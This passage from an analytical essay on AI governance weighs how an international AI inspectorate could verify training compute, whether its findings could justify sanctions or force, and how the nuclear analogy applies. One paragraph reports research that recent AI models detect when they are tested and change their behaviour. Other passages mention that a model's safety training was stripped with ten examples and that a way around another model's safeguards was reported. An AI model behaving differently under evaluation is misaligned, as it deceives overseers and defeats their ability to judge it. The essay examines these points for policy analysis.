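| Trager and colleagues | An International AI Organization, which certifies jurisdictions | Whether a country's laws and enforcement meet common standards | Other countries refuse its AI-made goods and may stop selling it AI hardware |
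| Macron's proposal | Not specified | Acceptance of the Paris Call's principles | Exclusion from markets |

Withholding chips could hurt a state badly, because so few companies make them. Belfield counts between one and three firms at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with at least six manufacturers for every item on the international control list for nuclear equipment. Gomes reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Most other countries must buy their chips or rent computing from abroad, so a ban would hurt them quickly. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and would affect China less each year as it learns to make its own.

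Gomes also warns that restrictions push AI work out of sight. In 2025 American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each. A state that loses its certificate may turn to such suppliers, and inspectors would know less about it than before, as happened with Iran. Gomes would therefore offer states supervised access to computing as an alternative to smuggling.

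All these designs also rely on detecting large amounts of computing, which misuse of an existing model may not require. Researchers whom Gomes cites removed the safety training from a commercial model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. That would fall below any computing threshold, so a country could remain in compliance while people within its borders used existing models dangerously.

A government can cut off access to AI without any of these institutions, as the United States did in June 2026. It ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models after someone reported a way around their safeguards. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time and turned both models off for everyone for 18 days. The episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and who could review it.

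## Would an AI body's finding license coercion as nuclear findings have?

An AI body's finding would probably license coercion too, but mainly as political cover and mainly against countries too weak to block it. If the United States and China ran an AI inspectorate together, their joint finding against a third country would carry more weight than the divided votes on Iran did, but it would not make an attack lawful. The finding might also come too late, because a country can finish a forbidden training run in a month, and governments that feared the result would have a reason to act before anyone voted.

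### The conditions behind the nuclear findings

Iraq, North Korea and Iran had all joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, so a finding of noncompliance meant they had broken their own promises. No government has yet made a comparable promise about AI training, and a treaty would bind only its members. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, imposed after it had left the NPT, as a precedent for acting against a state that leaves their proposed agreement. The precedent is narrower than they suggest, because the sanctions drew their authority from the Security Council, which can bind states that have made no such promise, rather than from the NPT.

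To enforce a limit on training computation, inspectors first have to find out how much computing a state has used. Calculations leave no residue like the uranium particles that inspectors can collect years later, as they did in Iran, and a chip looks the same whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues propose measuring power use at declared sites and rerunning some declared jobs to check that the results match. They also propose connecting chips there with slow cables, because training by 2025 methods needs much faster connections than ordinary use does. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an unreported job. All of these methods work only on chips that inspectors know about.

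How dangerous a given amount of computing is also changes. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent is as useful for a bomb today as it was in 1945, whereas better methods let AI developers do more with the same chips every year. Some improvements are sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design used in modern language models cut the computing needed about sevenfold. A state could therefore exceed the limit while training a harmless model, or train a dangerous one without reaching it.

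Inspectors could police a higher limit more easily. Belfield thinks the largest training run of 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Nobody could hide a run of that size, but a limit at that level would permit all smaller training runs, including most of what Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

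The draft's technical body would find it harder to get trusted evidence than the IAEA, which has its own inspectors and laboratories. It would rely heavily on national intelligence agencies and might struggle to find neutral staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, so an accused government could fairly question the neutrality of inspectors who had worked for them.

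Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, raises a problem that better staffing would not solve. Overseers need to be able to judge a system for themselves, but recent AI models can detect a test and change their behaviour. According to Rost, the problem remains even with full access to a model's internal settings and training logs. An inspectorate that only counted operations would avoid this problem, because it would not need to know what the model could do, but it would face the problem as soon as it tried to judge whether a model was dangerous. The findings that outsiders could check most easily would therefore be the least informative about the threat.

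Agreement among the great powers is the hardest condition to meet at the start. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of the bomb. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

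Once the United States and China had signed the draft AI treaty, however, their agreement on a particular case would be valuable. The IAEA Board adopted its June 2025 finding on Iran over Russian and Chinese opposition, but the AI treaty requires both the United States and China to support a finding. Other governments would therefore know that neither country was likely to defend the accused, which is the information that gives approval its value in Voeten's theory.

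The remaining condition is that the target cannot block the finding. The United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, and by Gomes's figures they have about 90 per cent of the computing power in large AI clusters. The proposed body could therefore make unwelcome findings only against the owners of the other 10 per cent. The IAEA Board has also been selective, but it can outvote any single member.

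Private companies make this worse. An American or Chinese company could train a model in a smaller country, and the draft would hold each state responsible for work done on its territory. The Council would probably agree more easily on a finding against the host state than on one against the company's home government.

### Critics and defenders of the nuclear comparison

Many of the critics Hatz cites object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that software is hard to detect and changes faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies do most AI work. Some also point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

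Another of their objections, that governments disagree about the risks of AI, matters most for coercion. Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear bomb could do, so governments that opposed an attack on Iran could still accept that an Iranian bomb would be dangerous. A government that regards superintelligence as a fantasy would see a strike on a data centre as an attack on a commercial rival, whatever an inspectorate had found.

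Defenders of the comparison mostly base their case on AI chips. Hatz reports Baker's argument that verifying compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than the verification problems nuclear arms control has already solved, if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods early. Hickey takes a related lesson from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which is to make permitted and restricted systems technically easier to tell apart. If developers did this with AI, a finding would depend less on guesses about what a model was for.

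Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, partly because it shows what to avoid. She cites the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. By one account in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty led by the United States and China could provoke the same suspicion in other countries. Both would stop training larger models but keep the powerful ones they already had, while other countries could not build their own.

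Hatz describes an idea that Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed from nuclear strategy, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers refrain from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. A state that relied on this threat would need no international finding, because it would judge the danger for itself. It could use a finding only to defend its decision to others.

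### A training run that takes 29 days

Suppose a country outside the draft treaty starts a training run that will slightly exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's strict limit. It has 1,000 H100 chips, which would have cost about $31 million in 2025. Each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40 per cent of its rated speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ a second and reach the limit after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

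The same run would take about five years with 16 chips, the most the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume a less precise number format, in which the chips work faster. On their assumption, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days.

The Board made its finding against Iran 37 months after the country's secret nuclear sites were exposed, and the first UN sanctions came 52 months after the exposure. At that pace, the country in the example could complete 38 runs before the finding and 54 before the sanctions. The comparison is a little unfair to the IAEA, because the Board deliberately delayed its finding while Iran negotiated. It could wait because Iran still needed years to build and run enough centrifuges, but an AI body would seldom have that much time.

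The draft sets much shorter deadlines. In the table, a member's intelligence agency identifies the site on day 10. That assumption is optimistic, since Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments could reliably find a cluster of 1,000 chips.

| Day | Computing done (FLOP) | If the country were a member | As a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | It should already have reported the run, and the draft would forbid it | It has no duty to report |
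| 10 | 3.5 × 10²³ | Another member complains | Any member with "credible evidence" may use force if it considers the case urgent |
| 11 to 12 | 4 × 10²³ | It must acknowledge the complaint | No deadline applies |
| 15 | 5.2 × 10²³ | It must have explained itself | No deadline applies |
| 16, at the earliest | 5.5 × 10²³ | Inspectors enter, if the Council approved the visit at once | The Council may ask for information but cannot require a visit |
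| 29 | 10²⁴ | The run passes the strict limit | The run passes the strict limit |

Inspectors could reach a member country with almost two weeks to spare, but this country is not a member, so the complaint procedure does not apply and the draft goes straight from suspicion to Protective Action. The draft requires milder steps first, except in emergencies or "time-sensitive situations". Sanctions would hardly hurt a country within 19 days, so a government could call almost any run of this length time-sensitive. That government could bomb the site on day 10, and the Council would examine the evidence afterwards.

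On day 10 the country would have done only about a third of the computing that the draft forbids, so an attacker would need evidence of how long the country intended to continue. The draft allows for this by covering actors who "imminently" intend to break the limits, but intentions are much harder to prove than the existence of chips.

If governments waited for the run to finish, the country could also copy the trained model, which is a computer file, to other sites or publish it before a strike destroyed the chips. Hatz notes that the release of trained models has no direct nuclear parallel. Governments that feared this model would therefore want to act before day 29, which leaves little time for a vote.

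Yet the model might be ordinary. DeepSeek used about three times as much computing to train V3, which anyone can download. Scher and colleagues chose their limit because it was "below the level at which we expect AIs to be dangerous" with the training methods of 2025. Better methods would make the same run more worrying, but an attacker could not tell from the amount of computing alone whether the country had such methods.

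An AI body could gain time by making findings about hidden chips as well as training runs. Nuclear inspectors similarly account for uranium long before anyone could turn it into a bomb. A country needs time to buy, ship and install 1,000 chips, and sellers keep records. The draft already makes an undeclared cluster a violation for members. For non-members, evidence of smuggling could give governments months of warning before training began.

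This would not help if developers learned to train large models across many small sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips contain about as many chips as the cluster in the example. Under the draft, they would count as one cluster if they worked together over a network, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Belfield acknowledges that such advances would weaken the case for his proposals too.

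### Can a treaty permit force against a country that never joined?

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The country in the example therefore breaks no treaty by training its model, although Article XII would treat the training run as a violation. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

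Treaty members can still promise each other not to retaliate for an attack on a non-member, but they cannot give up that country's rights. It could defend itself, ask its allies for help and complain to the Security Council. An ally that belonged to the treaty would have promised both to defend the country and to accept the attack.

A treaty gives way to the UN Charter where the two conflict, and under the Vienna Convention it is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. Most international lawyers consider the ban on aggression such a rule. The convention does not let a court remove the offending clause and keep the rest. If Article XII authorised aggression, the treaty's limits on chips and training could therefore be void too.

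A defender of the draft would answer that Article XII invokes self-defence under the Charter and that a court should read it as permitting nothing more. That reading would probably save the treaty, but Article XII would then authorise only attacks that were already lawful.

The Security Council offers governments a better way to bind states outside a treaty. Its resolution 1540 of 2004 required every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. This bound India, Israel and Pakistan, although none of them had joined the NPT. The Council could similarly require all states to report large AI clusters if nine members voted in favour and no permanent member vetoed it. A government willing to sign the draft treaty should be willing to vote for this, so the United States and China would already be in favour. They would still need to persuade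 Russia, Britain and France not to veto it.

### Would the threat of extinction count as self-defence?

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten everyone, and that its speed might leave no time to respond. Their argument resembles the last-chance reading of self-defence, but with a greater danger and less warning than in the nuclear cases. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at about 10 per cent. A government that believed a particular training run carried anything like that risk would be hard to persuade to wait for an attack, because there might be no survivors.

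But the 10 per cent figure applies to AI development as a whole, not to a single training run. The model in the example would need less computing than dozens of existing models that have not destroyed humanity. A government would have to show why this one was different, perhaps with evidence of a new training method.

Self-defence also assumes an impending attack, but a country developing dangerous AI might not intend to harm anyone. The doctrine of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent peril, fits a possible AI accident better. But under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression, so a government that relied on it might justify seizing assets but not an act of aggression.

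The argument would also permit too much. If a small chance of an enormous disaster justifies force, it does so most clearly against the countries that train the largest models. Any nuclear-armed state worried about American AI could then claim a right to bomb American data centres. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by getting the leading powers to stop training such models. Until those powers stopped, few governments would want a legal rule that exposed the United States and China to attack.

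The claim would be much stronger if scientists from rival countries agreed that a particular system was close to escaping human control and that no milder step could stop it. Even the strict view of imminence might then be hard to defend. The draft's presumption about unauthorised training lets a state act on much less than that.

### Ways to narrow the licence

An AI body could separate its technical reports from political decisions. Inspectors would publish what they had measured, how confident they were and what they did not know, and governments would then decide what to do. The draft makes this separation less clear because either the United States or China can veto the technical body's decisions. Exempting factual reports from that veto would help, as would dropping the presumption about a developer's purpose.

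Separate reports would not prevent misuse, as the invasion of Iraq showed. But a clear report would help undecided governments see when an attacker claimed more than the inspectors had found.

A treaty could also limit the penalties to sanctions and state that no finding authorises force. The Security Council did this less directly when it cited Article 41 against Iran. Belfield proposes withholding advanced chips from offending companies as well as countries. Penalties on companies would spare a country whose government had not known about the run. A treaty ban on force would not stop a government from claiming self-defence, as Israel and the United States did in 2025.

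Expiry dates make more sense for AI findings than they did for Iraq, where the Council's finding of breach outlasted the weapons programmes. An owner can move chips in days, and a training limit can become outdated within a year. Findings could lapse after thirty days unless renewed, as the draft's emergency limits do. The body should need a fresh report to renew a finding, so that members could not do so out of habit. An offender might wait for the finding to lapse, and an impatient government might attack before it did. Inspectors would therefore need time to gather new evidence before the deadline.

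The most important reform would make Security Council members subject to the same findings as other states. An accused state could lose its vote in its own case. The UN Charter has a similar rule for the peaceful settlement of disputes, although Council members have rarely followed it. Without such a reform, smaller countries would have good reason to see an AI finding as an order from the two strongest powers.

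Removing the veto over sanctions would be the hardest reform to obtain. Bernard Baruch, who presented the 1946 plan, insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the nuclear rules, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. The United States and China might refuse an AI treaty for the same reason. They might accept a compromise in which each could block sanctions, but not an inspection of itself or a factual report about itself. A public finding against the United States would not force it to stop, but it would give American legislators and allied governments something to cite.

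Finally, the treaty could require members to get approval before using force. In the example, the technical body might have three days to check the intelligence and the Council two more to vote. If both met their deadlines, members would have a decision on day 15, with two weeks of the run left. The draft's tight timetable for complaints suggests that its drafters consider such speed possible. Without a valid claim of self-defence, only the Security Council could make the attack lawful, so the coalition should still seek the Security Council's authorisation after giving its own approval. If an intelligence agency found the site on day 27, there would be no time for these steps, and a frightened government would probably act alone.

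### Does a finding without consequences deter anyone?

Supporters of Article XII can object that these limits would leave the body able only to criticise, and can point to how little the findings on Syria and North Korea achieved. Scher and colleagues regard the threat of force as central to their agreement. They think the threat must be credible even to a government that expects to benefit from superintelligence, because such a government would not hold back out of fear of the technology.

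The objection is strongest when a country already has the chips it needs. A later import ban would not interrupt its training run, and a finding published on day 20 might only encourage it to hurry. Sabotage or bombing might be the only way to stop it in time.

For countries that still need to buy chips, the threat of losing access could be a powerful deterrent, even without a threat of war. The effect would depend on whether the United States and China enforced a ban on chip sales together. Sanctions on North Korea worked much better while China enforced them, and a treaty that both powers had written would start with China's support.

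Fear of attack can also lead governments to hide what they are doing, as Iran does with its enriched uranium. A country that expected strikes on its data centres would have similar reasons to keep inspectors out and spread its chips across small sites. Inspectors would then know less, and other governments would feel more pressure to act on weak evidence.

Members could reduce this danger by attaching different consequences to different findings. An undeclared cluster or a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP could lead to inspections and the loss of chip imports. Force would require Security Council approval and evidence that the particular system threatened a catastrophe. Such evidence would be hard to get before the system had been trained.
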